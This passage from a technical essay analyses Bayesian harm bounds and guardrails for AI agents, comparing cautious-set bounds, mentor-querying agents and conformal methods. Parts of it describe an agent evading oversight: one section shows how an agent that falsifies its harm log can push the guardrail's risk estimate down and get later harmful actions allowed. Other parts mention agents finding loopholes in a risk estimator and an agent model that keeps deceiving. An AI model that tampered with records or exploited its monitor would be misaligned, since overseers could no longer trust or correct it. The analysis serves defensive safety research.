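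The factor doesn't cancel if the choice depended on something missing from the record. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart problems from electrocardiograms, points out that clinical judgment partly determines which patients get a diagnostic test. The patients with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample. Similarly, suppose clerks used to open every file before deciding whether to delete it, and only one deletion in 1,000 did harm. An agent that deletes files unopened might do harm 30% of the time. If the log doesn't include the clerks' check and no theory allows for it, the model is wrong, and the guardrail will apply the clerks' rate to the agent.

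#### Beliefs that choices keep in place

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe how choices and beliefs can sustain each other when the model may be wrong. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time an agent takes action $a$, $Q_a$ the true distribution of its outcomes, and $P_{\tau,a}$ the distribution under theory $\tau$. The theories that fit the agent's own data best are

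$$T(\sigma)=\arg\min_\tau\sum_a\sigma(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_a\,\|\,P_{\tau,a})$$

The shares form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief that puts all its weight on theories in $T(\sigma)$ makes every action the agent takes optimal. If behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. An action the agent never takes has $\sigma(a)=0$ and adds nothing to the sum, so the data don't restrict what the agent believes about it.

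This can make a guardrail permanently overcautious. Suppose it blocks any action with a reported risk above 5%. Two theories have equal prior weights and disagree only about an archive folder. The true theory puts the risk of a deletion there at 0.1%, and the false theory puts it at 20%. Both are in the cautious set, so the guardrail blocks every deletion from the archive. The weights are still equal after a million deletions elsewhere. With $\alpha$ = 0.02, 18 harmless deletions from the archive would remove the false theory from the set, but the guardrail never allows any.

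The bound is valid throughout, since 20% is more than 0.1%, but it is far too high, and the agent's own data never lower it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Here, a person who knew the archive was safe could do this by deleting the 18 files.

The opposite error can last just as long. Suppose the agent never touches backup drives because ordinary folders free up more space. The true theory has a prior weight of 1% and puts the risk of deleting from backup drives at 60%. A rival theory has the other 99% and puts that risk at 1%. Because 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 is less than 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, the i.i.d. rule uses the rival's estimate and reports 1%. The theories make the same predictions about everything else, so work in ordinary folders never changes this result. When the agent runs out of ordinary files and turns to the backups, the guardrail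 allows the first deletion.

A cautious set with $\delta$ = 0.05 and $\alpha$ below 0.0005 would report 60% and block it. But if the class lacks the theory that puts the risk at 60%, the cautious set also reports 1%.

Even trying an action may not correct a false belief about it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that chooses between an honest action and a deceptive one, where deception brings a higher reward unless the agent gets caught. The agent considers only a fixed range of values for the chance of getting caught. If it deceives, it settles on the value in that range closest to the truth. Suppose deception is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below 5%, the true chance is 20%, and the range runs from 1% to 4%. The agent settles on 4% and keeps deceiving no matter how often it gets caught, because its range excludes the true value.

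#### Behaviour that never settles

An agent with a wrong model may also keep switching between actions. In the standard example, which Esponda and Pouzo trace to Nyarko (1991), a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and sells on average 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist considers only demand lines that are too flat. After a long run at the low price, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68. The monopolist raises the price but sells only 2 units, and the lines that fit those sales predict more revenue at the low price. In the long run the monopolist charges the high price about one time in 36, but never stops returning to it. A guardrail with a wrong model class could similarly alternate between blocking a harmful kind of action and allowing it.

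An action is stable if an agent with nearly the right beliefs for it will probably stick to it. According to Esponda and Pouzo's review, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) proved that an action is stable exactly when it is the only best choice under every belief that fits the data it produces. Even if the agent never settles on one action, the share of time spent on each may converge, and Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto's *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) provides tools for working out those shares.

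Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) showed that a tiny error can ruin learning. In one of their examples, an agent learns about its ability and puts in less effort as it becomes more certain. Its chance of success is its ability times its effort, plus a base rate. Suppose the base rate is 31% but the agent believes it is 30%. The agent's true ability is 0.2, but it also considers 0.6 possible. Whenever its effort is below 0.025, the wrong ability fits the data better because it makes up for the missing percentage point. So as the agent approaches certainty about its true ability, its low effort produces data that favour the wrong one. An operator who checks a system less often as confidence grows could have the same problem.

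Some of these problems can arise with a correct model if the prior is spread over a continuum. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) studies explanations that fit the data equally well. The posterior concentrates on those that need few coincidences and still fit fairly well when the coincidences are only approximate. In one example, two explanations fit a worker's stalled career perfectly: a complete lack of ability, which takes one coincidence, and circumstances that exactly cancel real ability, which take two. The posterior weight near the second shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of observations $n$ grows, even if that explanation is true.

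The floor for the cautious set doesn't prevent this, because a smooth prior gives zero weight to each single parameter value. Jin also shows that an agent with a correct model can cycle between actions forever, though only for true parameter values whose total prior weight is zero.

### When the record of harm can be corrupted

A guardrail that learns from records of harm depends on those records being right. As long as the log is correct, the relative weights of the earlier theories of real harm and recorded harm stay the same, so the log gives no evidence for real harm over recorded harm.

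Until the log first fails, the theory of real harm describes the data correctly, so a small enough $\alpha$ keeps it in the cautious set with high probability. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a file and then edit the log. The risk is 90% under the theory of real harm but 1% under the theory of recorded harm, because the edited log will show no harm. The guardrail uses the higher figure and blocks the action. As Bengio and colleagues note, this result depends on tampering counting as harmful under the theory of real harm.

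After that, a single falsified entry can push the theory of real harm out of the cautious set, as in the earlier example of a wiped log. The guardrail then estimates the risk of the next edit at 1% and allows that one too. People may not notice when this begins, especially if the log first fails for an innocent reason, such as a full disk.

Adding a theory which predicts that the deletion does real harm but the edited log shows none could extend the guarantee past that point. The original theory of real harm failed because it was wrong about the log. The new one would fit the clean log as well as the theory of recorded harm does, so the falsified entry wouldn't count against it. The data could never prove it right, but with a small enough $\alpha$ it would stay in the cautious set and keep the reported risk high.

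### Failures of independence and failures of the model

The i.i.d. rule fails for the backup message even though the model is correct, and it fails for the untouched backup drives even if the true theory is in the class. The cautious set fixes both cases, where the problem is the i.i.d. assumption. It can't fix the cases where the model is wrong, which are the copied reports, the clerks' unrecorded check, the agent whose theories don't include a 20% risk, and the falsified log. In the blocked archive, neither the model nor the bound fails, but the guardrail prevents the agent from collecting the data that would make the bound useful.

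Dependent data therefore don't break the cautious-set bound by themselves, but they make realizability harder to satisfy. To count as true, a theory has to be right about who chose the observations, which of them are copies and whether the log is accurate, as well as about what causes harm.

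## What can be promised about a request unlike any seen before?

If the true theory is in the hypothesis class, the cautious-set bound of Bengio and colleagues covers every context, seen or not, so a new request needs no special treatment. A new request becomes dangerous when the true theory is missing from the class, because a theory can fit every past observation and still be wrong about the new case.

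### When the data contain no warning

Suppose the agent in the earlier example with ordinary folders and backup drives has never touched a backup drive. The log then covers only ordinary folders, which the folder theory describes perfectly. The backup theory still loses about 0.02 nats per observation, so with $\alpha$ = 0.02 it typically drops out of the cautious set after about 190 observations. From then on the guardrail reports a 0.1% risk for deletions from backup drives, half of which would do harm.

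When backup drives made up one case in 1,000, an operator could find this error by checking those cases separately. Now the log contains none, and the folder theory passes every test against it.

In the weakened guarantee for a nearly right theory, the factor $K$, which measures how badly the theory predicts the data, is exactly 1 here, so the guarantee never degrades. But the theory underestimates the harm of a backup deletion by 49.9 percentage points, and the log contains no information about that error.

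Realizability would fix this. Suppose the class also has a third theory, with a prior weight of 1%, that is right about both folders and backups. It fits the log as well as the folder theory does, so its posterior settles at about 2%. Any cut-off below that level keeps it in the set, and the guardrail reports 50%. But a theory that puts the risk at 99% can fit the log equally well, and if both are in the set the guardrail reports 99%. For a novel request, the bound can therefore be valid and still depend almost entirely on the prior and $\alpha$.

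### How LawZero's 2026 paper connects the future to the past

Bengio and colleagues (2026) call the rule that determines whether a fact is true its mechanism. They explicitly assume that every future fact shares its mechanism with some past fact (Requirement 3.32), on the grounds that causal laws, such as the laws of physics, do not change over time. Whatever can be learned from the data about a mechanism then also applies to later events.

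The requirement can hold even if past data never tested the mechanism on the inputs that matter. Suppose a single function determines whether a deletion does harm, and one of its inputs is whether the file is on a backup drive. Folder deletions and backup deletions share this function, so the requirement holds. But if no past deletion involved a backup drive, the function's output for files on one can't be learned from the data. Predictions for those files then depend on the prior, which may, for instance, favour simpler functions, and the simplest function may ignore the drive.

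The paper also shows, in Proposition 4.14, that the share of deployment queries on which a predictor is insufficiently cautious tends to zero as training continues. For a chosen level $\rho$, the predictor fails on a query if its probability is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 while the posterior probability is more than $\rho$ from that same value. With $\rho$ = 2%, it would fail by putting a risk below 1% when the posterior puts it above 2%. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all deployment queries.

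This guarantee applies to the distribution of queries, not to each query. After any finite amount of training, a predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries, much as well-established scientific theories fail when new experiments reach untested conditions (Remark 4.15). If one query in a million leads to an overconfident prediction, a system that answers a billion queries will make a thousand such predictions, and the proposition doesn't limit how harmful they are.

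An agent can also make rare queries common. Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 proposition uses the distribution of queries that deployment produces, so it could cover such an agent, but only if the predictor also converges on the queries the agent seeks out.

The 2026 guardrail withholds an answer because the estimated harm is too high, not because the request is unfamiliar. The paper does recommend wider margins and abstention where the predictor's error is large, but on an unfamiliar request someone first has to find out that it is.

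### Letting a mentor take the first step

An agent that can't judge a new situation could ask somebody who can. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a Bayesian agent that does this. It collects theories in order of posterior weight, starting with the highest, until they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of those theories, and it follows the plan for which this worst case is best. At each step, it instead lets a mentor, such as a person, choose the action if a theory of the world and a theory of the mentor, both drawn from the posterior, suggest that the mentor would do better by a random margin. It also defers to the mentor if the worst case for every plan is zero reward.

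Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Call such an event $E$, and let $\tau_E$ be a theory that agrees with the truth until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. In the notation used for harm bounds, the theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{the agent itself ever causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{P(\tau_E)}$$

where $P(\tau_E)$ is the prior weight of the pessimistic theory. Until $E$ happens, $\tau_E$ and the true theory make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The true theory's weight is unlikely to fall very far, and so $\tau_E$ probably stays among the top theories if $\beta$ is close enough to 1. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either finds a better plan or asks the mentor.

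The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But their class of theories must contain the true theory and all the corresponding pessimistic ones, and checking whether $E$ has happened must fit within the theories' computing limits. Broadening the class has the same drawback here as it does for the cautious set, since $\beta$ has to move closer to 1 as $P(\tau_E)$ shrinks.

#### Pessimistic doubles without a true theory

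The same mechanism can protect against novelty even when the true theory is missing. Cohen and Hutter don't discuss this case, but it follows from their argument. In the earlier example, where the log has no backup drives, we can give the folder theory a double that makes the same predictions until the first deletion from a backup drive, then predicts certain harm. The double fits the log exactly as well as the truth does, so Ville's inequality limits how far its weight can fall. With a prior weight of 1%, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $\alpha$ below 0.0005, it stays in the cautious set with probability at least 95% until the agent first touches a backup drive. The guardrail therefore blocks that first deletion, even if no theory in the class is right about backups.

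This works because the folder theory is right about the past, a weaker condition than being right about everything. But it makes the guardrail very cautious, because almost every action is the first of its kind in some respect. For example, it may be the first to delete a file of a particular size on a Tuesday. Under a program-length prior, a double needs extra bits to describe its event, which lowers its weight. $\alpha$ then determines how short the description of a novelty must be for the guardrail to react. The description "first deletion from a backup drive" is short if the theories already represent drives, but may be long otherwise.

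Protection also weakens after the first precedent. Suppose the mentor deletes one file from a backup drive and it turns out that nobody needed it, which happens half the time in this example. That outcome rules out the double, so 0.1% may again be the highest estimate in the set.

#### What the mentor guarantee leaves out

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking tends to zero, but they give no rate for either. They point out that regret bounds are impossible in general environments, since an agent can fall into a trap before learning to avoid it. Computing the posterior is also intractable except for very simple classes.

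In another example from the paper, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$, so it doesn't simply copy the mentor. Let $E$ be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the choices aren't from a fair coin. The mentor acting alone would probably never cause $E$, but the agent and mentor together cause it with probability 1. If the safety theorem covers this event and $\beta$ is close to 1, the mentor must usually take the final step. Similarly, a person who picks a sensible action each time they are asked could complete a harmful sequence they would never have started.

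### Asking when the leading theories disagree

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues developed a year later asks for help when its leading theories of the demonstrator disagree about what to do. In their travel-agency experiment, two of the three clients each needed a recommendation only about once in 16 steps. After 1,000 steps, plausible theories assigned probabilities between 11% and 44% to one combination of restaurant features for one of these clients. The imitator used 11% and added the difference to its probability of asking for help. Here disagreement does reflect lack of experience, and the true theory is among those the imitator considers.

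Under one theorem, the imitator may ask infinitely many questions, but their frequency must fall towards zero. Under another, a bad event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, leaving aside runs in which the true policy drops out of the set. This safety guarantee covers whole sequences of actions and needs no description of the event.

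The theorem's limit is far too weak to use. For a single step with two possible actions, a true policy with a prior weight of one half, and $\alpha$ = 0.01, the limit falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about 10⁻²¹⁴. For 1,000 steps, that probability has to be below about 10⁻²¹⁴⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues suspect that better rates may exist, so the weakness may reflect the method of proof more than the imitator.

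### Asking when a request is far from past experience

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a posterior over theories of the world. In each round, an agent sees an input described by $n$ numbers and either acts or asks a mentor. A payoff function $\mu_t$ gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never sees this chance and learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe, minus the agent's.

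Their key assumption is *local generalization*, which limits the harm of using the mentor's answer for one input on a similar input. With $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action on input $x$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If the inputs $x$ and $x'$ are close together, copying the answer from $x'$ can reduce safety by at most a little. The constant $L$ sets how fast the possible reduction grows with distance.

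#### An impossibility result

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are i.i.d. numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

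The proof divides the interval into many short sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Because the sections are short, each wrong action carries only a small risk, but the risks add up. For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, $L$ = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the sections get no question, so the agent guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000.

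#### What becomes possible with a simpler mentor

The proof requires that the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive results assume that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, measured by its VC or Littlestone dimension. When the VC dimension is used, the inputs must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't concentrate them on a few hard cases.

The algorithm runs a standard learning method that weights the candidate policies by how well they match the mentor's answers. Before following the method's choice, the agent finds the nearest past question that the mentor answered with the same action. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the loss from each one to $L$ times the threshold.

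Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to an agent whose actions change what it faces later, sometimes permanently. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the total reward each collects on its own path. An agent that ruins its future in the first step therefore can't excuse itself by doing as well as possible afterwards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for $n$ features and $T$ rounds are:

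| Goal | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid catastrophe (2024) | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ |
| Avoid catastrophe (2025) | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Collect reward when errors are permanent (2025) | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

In the first two rows, total regret goes to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. This is a much stronger guarantee than low average regret, which would still allow catastrophes to keep happening. The guarantee also holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so nobody has to write down a theory of harm.

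The main practical obstacle is the number of questions the agent asks. With ten features, the 2025 bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks like $T^{-1/22}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes 10²² times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds only barely sublinear when the number of features, $n$, is large, and suggest starting with recorded examples so that the agent needn't ask about everything.

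The other obstacle is that the algorithm needs exact distances under an encoding for which local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they describe building such a detector as a major open problem. If the encoding of a deletion records the file's size and age but not its drive, a backup file can be at distance zero from a harmless duplicate, so the agent won't ask about it. Local generalization then fails too, because the same encoded input can be safe or dangerous.

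These results therefore assume realizability about the mentor instead of the world, and add an assumption about similarity. These assumptions may be better for a file-clearing agent, since a careful clerk's rules are much simpler than a theory of who will need which file.

### Blind spots that all the theories share

Disagreement between theories can't reveal that a request is new if every plausible theory makes the same prediction about it. In the log without backup drives, suppose no plausible theory's prediction depends on which drive a file is on. The theories then all predict 0.1%, so neither the cautious set nor a rule based on disagreement triggers an intervention.

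More theories help if their errors are independent. Ten theories that each have a 50% chance of missing a danger will then all miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the designers left the relevant feature out of every theory in the class. The chance that all the theories miss the danger is then at least 20%, however many more theories from that class are added.

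Pessimistic doubles solve this by building disagreement about first events into the class, while distance checks don't use the theories' predictions at all. Both still depend on a description of the world in which the new case looks new, so either can fail if that description leaves out a relevant feature. The doubles seem less fragile because they can be defined using anything in the recorded history, although an awkward description lowers their prior weight.

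Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even if the mentor could be trusted never to produce it. In all of these theorems the mentor chooses the action, so they don't cover a guardrail that relies on a person to approve the agent's own plan. That person has a harder task, because they must recognise danger in a plan they didn't make.

### Testing whether a guardrail recognises novelty

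In Kotte's tests, thresholds from one dataset usually failed on questions from another, which shows that error rates can change a great deal on unfamiliar data. The tests do not establish whether the system could have recognised the new questions as unfamiliar and withheld its answers for that reason.

An average over all requests isn't enough to show how well a bound will hold for a new kind of request. In their bandit experiment, Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious set's figure was at least as high as the true risk, over 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose at random. With a large $\alpha$, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the figure was usually too low. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions. These underestimates occurred even in a favourable test, where the model class contained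 the true model.

A more informative test would leave whole kinds of danger out of the data. Researchers would fix the theories, the encoding and all thresholds, then present harmful requests of the missing kinds. The important cases are those where the guardrail's estimate is below its blocking threshold but the true risk is above it. The test would measure how often the system abstains or asks for help in those cases. It would also measure how often the system does so for familiar, harmless requests, because otherwise a system that always abstains would get a perfect score.

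The number of kinds of request tested matters more than the number of requests, since a system that misses one request of a new kind will probably miss others like it. If the system recognises all of 20 independently chosen kinds, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for new kinds is about 14%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 kinds without a miss.

The limit also assumes that the test kinds resemble the ones that will appear later, and researchers can only leave out dangers they have thought of. A better test would be to freeze the system and try it on incidents that happen afterwards. Several years of good results would be real evidence for one setting, such as file management, if the incidents were varied enough. A few confident misses on new kinds of harm would show that the system can't be relied on to abstain.

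Some kinds of novelty are easy to recognise. An operator can check the log to see whether an agent has ever deleted anything from a particular drive, and can send every first deletion from a drive to a person without any theory of harm. It is harder to recognise requests that are new in a way nobody thought to record.

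## Are the weaker bounds useful for deciding what to block?

An operator who has a bound still has to choose a threshold for blocking actions and accept losing the benefits of the blocked ones. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small simulated problem, where they could compute the posterior exactly and compare each guardrail with one that was given the true model.

### The exploding bandit

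The agent in this experiment repeatedly picks one of ten options, called arms, and receives a random reward. At the start of each episode, every arm gets some of ten possible features, chosen at random, which the agent can see. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features increase the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and single rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible strings as equally probable. It updates its beliefs after each reward and favours arms with a high expected reward, but sometimes tries others.

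If a reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This imitates a conflict between safety and what the user wants, such as profit. The level, about 4.1, is the mean reward of an episode's best arm, averaged over episodes. An arm with a mean reward of 2 therefore causes an explosion on about 2% of pulls, an arm with a mean of 3 on about 13%, and an arm with a mean of 4 on about 45%.

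Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each. Each guardrail rejects an arm when its estimate of the risk exceeds a threshold, and an episode ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. Three of the guardrails estimate the risk using the i.i.d. rule, the cautious set and the posterior average, respectively. The fourth, a "cheating" guardrail, uses the risk under the true string.

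The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 10%. Its estimates are exact, so the 10% threshold must be too loose. At that threshold, the guardrail accepts an arm with a 2% risk of explosion on each pull, and an agent that pulled such an arm 25 times would cause an explosion in more than a third of episodes. The posterior average also prevented explosions at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

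The results for the cautious set depended heavily on the cut-off $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more reward by taking the extra risk, up to a point, but at a threshold of 10% it began to explode too early to benefit. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail was about as strict as the i.i.d. rule and rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. Intermediate values gave results similar to the posterior average, with sometimes fewer and sometimes more explosions.

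The theorem is informative only at very cautious settings, where $\alpha$ is tiny. Each string has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-1{,}024\,\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, this bound is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005.

The guardrail is so strict there because, with $\alpha$ below 0.001, all 1,024 strings are in the cautious set at the first step, including the one under which every feature adds to the reward. The guardrail therefore calculates each arm's risk as if all its features did. For an arm with five features, this gives a risk of 81%, while the posterior average is 14%. At a threshold of 10%, the guardrail accepts only arms with two features or fewer. In 57% of episodes no arm has so few, so the episode ends before the first pull. At a threshold of 1%, 90%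 of episodes end this way.

The first step also shows why, with a large $\alpha$, the guardrail's figure was usually too low for arms with a 50% risk but high enough for most arms overall. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the set contains only two of the 1,024 equally probable strings. If ties are broken at random, the higher of the two strings' estimates is at least as high as the true risk at least two times in three, because the true string is no more likely than either of the other two to give the highest estimate. But both strings are most likely to underestimate the risk of the most dangerous arms. For an arm with five features, four of which actually give a reward, they both do so 66% of the time.

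The true string was always among the 1,024 candidates, and the agent knew the correct size of the random variation in rewards. The experiment therefore measures how much reward the agent loses by being cautious when realizability holds, and provides no evidence about what happens when the true theory is missing. It is also too small to show a practical problem. Bengio and colleagues expect that approximating the cautious set for a realistic class of theories will be much harder than approximating the posterior.

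### How small risks add up

A threshold applies to one action, but an agent takes many. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{25}\approx0.93$$

Bengio and colleagues give this figure in a footnote. To keep the total risk over $N$ actions at $q$, each action can have a risk of at most

$$p=1-(1-q)^{1/N}\approx\frac{q}{N}$$

For a total of 1% over a million actions, this is about one in 100 million.

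If each action's risk is at most $p$ given everything that has happened before it, the total risk over $N$ actions is at most $Np$, even if the actions are dependent. Since the cautious set's $\delta$ covers the whole run, an operator who wants a total of 1% could set $\delta$ to 0.5% and divide the other 0.5% among the actions, which allows each a risk of one in 200 million.

Limits this small are very hard to justify with data. Under the rule for clean records, an operator would need about 300 million trials, all harmless, to support a limit of one in 100 million with 95% confidence. *agent-risk* (2026), a study of how to assess changes to AI agents, proves a lower bound on the average number of test episodes that any certification procedure needs. For the same limit, the formula gives at least 1.7 billion episodes if the test should wrongly pass a system above the limit at most 5% of the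 time and pass a system with half the permitted harm rate 95% of the time.

A trusted theory can replace some of the data, but only if it is extremely accurate. If the risk of a request under the theory is one in a billion, the KL-ball formula guarantees a true risk below one in 100 million only when the theory's error on that request is less than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

These calculations assume that every action's risk is right at the limit. Most actions are much safer, so a fixed limit for each one wastes most of the permitted risk. A running budget is more flexible because the guardrail adds up the risks it reports and stops the agent only when the sum reaches 1%. But an overcautious bound uses up this budget quickly. In the earlier example of files with a verified copy, the engineers could support a bound of 0.1% per deletion. Ten deletions would exhaust the budget, even if the true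 risk of each was one in a billion.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues mention budgets that accumulate during deployment and budgets that reset with each episode. When harm is permanent, resetting the budget hides the accumulated risk. If each of a thousand episodes has a fresh 1% budget, the chance of at least one harm can be 99.996%.

The strict limits are for harms that must not happen even once. For minor harms, an operator may not need to keep the total small. A company might accept losing ten unimportant files in a million deletions, which allows an average risk of one in 100,000 per deletion.

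### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What it bounds | Covers one action? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. Bayesian bound | True theory in the class, i.i.d. data, theories that data can tell apart | True probability of harm | Yes, after an unknown number of observations | May block harmless actions for a long time |
| Weak bound for dependent data | True theory in the class, with known prior weight | True probability of harm | Yes | Limit often exceeds 100% |
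| Cautious set | True theory in the class, with prior weight above $\alpha/\delta$ | True probability of harm | Yes | Blocks most actions when $\alpha$ is small |
| Cautious set with a nearly right theory | A theory in the class that predicts the data almost correctly | True probability of harm, minus that theory's own error | Yes, up to an unknown error | Chance of failure grows over time |
| Tempered posterior | A theory in the class that predicts the data almost correctly | True probability of harm, minus that theory's own error | Yes, up to an unknown error | Lasts longer, but so do false alarms |
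| Scoring theories on harm alone | A theory in the class that is right about harm | True probability of harm | Yes | Needs records of harm and ignores other evidence |
| PAC-Bayes | I.i.d. data for future losses; no such condition for past ones | Average loss | No | Needs many recorded losses |
| Worst case in a KL ball | Truth close to a trusted theory on this request | True probability of harm | Yes | Blocks nearly everything when harm is rare |
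| Infra-Bayesian regret bounds | Truth inside the sets of at least one hypothesis | Total regret | No | Exploration can cause harm |
| Bayesian average as a forecaster | Nothing about the data | Extra log-loss compared with any theory in the class | No | Can miss several harms before it adapts |
| Conformal risk control | Exchangeable data or a known shift | Expected loss on the next request | No | Needs calibration data; a poor score causes false alarms |
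| Conformal policy control | A safe old policy and known action probabilities | Expected loss of the new policy | No | Agent must stay close to old behaviour |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Feedback after every round | Share of rounds with an error | No | Errors can come in a row |
| Certified guardrail prompt | Attacks like those in the calibration set | Share of attacks missed | No | Needs at least 51 attacks for a 10% target with 20 prompts |
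| Repeated trials | Independent trials under the same conditions | Rate of harm | Only if someone can repeat it | About $3/p$ harmless trials for a limit of $p$ |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | True theory and its pessimistic doubles in the class | Chance that the agent is first to cause a new kind of event | Covers the whole run | Many questions to the mentor |
| Imitation with questions | Demonstrator's true policy in the class | Chance of a bad event, given the demonstrator's | Covers the whole run | Many questions; limit too weak to use |
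| Asking when inputs are far from past ones | Simple mentor, and similar inputs that call for similar actions | Extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor | Covers the whole run | Questions in nearly every round when there are many features |
| 2026 theorem on training | Few dangerous predictors at any loss level, and training that doesn't favour them | Chance that training produces a dangerous predictor | Covers the whole deployment | Nobody can compute its two constants directly |

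A high figure from the cautious set is a reason to pause and investigate an action, even if every theory in the class is wrong, because it means that at least one plausible theory predicts danger. A low figure is a reason to allow the action only if the class contains a theory that would predict the danger. The unverifiable assumption therefore matters most when the guardrail allows an action.

This argument assumes that blocking is safe. Bengio and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2026 paper and note that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. For example, a guardrail for an agent that runs a power grid can't simply block actions during an emergency. It needs a safe default action instead.

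### False assurance or partial protection?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, argue that a precise-looking limit leads people to trust it more than its assumptions justify. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, collected and answered their objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Andrew Dickson, whom she quotes, argues that proofs can only be about simplified and uncertain representations of the world. He would find it much more reasonable for researchers to offer rough estimates of failure rates instead of strong proofs. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance, which he considers impossible.

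Dietterich's objection applies to the harm bound, because a posterior measures uncertainty only among the theories in the class. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises a similar objection.

Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit so that people can examine them. A model also needs only to be *sound*, not exact. Everything it implies must be true, but it can leave other questions open. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. She also wants a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative policy if they diverge.

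Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the programme's founding paper was drafted, was not persuaded. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He also complained that advocates limit the method to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but say it matters because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees.

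The complaint about domains partly holds for Bayesian guardrails. Ammann considers her approach promising for electrical grids and supply chains but unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be formally specified. Her defence of sound models therefore gives little support to LawZero's predictor, which works with natural language.

A bound can still be useful even when a monitor is also needed. A monitor can catch errors that show up in the data before anything goes wrong, but it would have detected the folder theory's error about backup drives only after the first harmful deletion.

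Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the founding paper, disagreed with Hatfield-Dodds in the same discussion. He argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find whatever weaknesses remain. His example is a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper ensures that the machine makes nothing else. That guarantee is much easier to support than a harm bound, because the board has already decided what is harmful and the proof only has to cover the machine.

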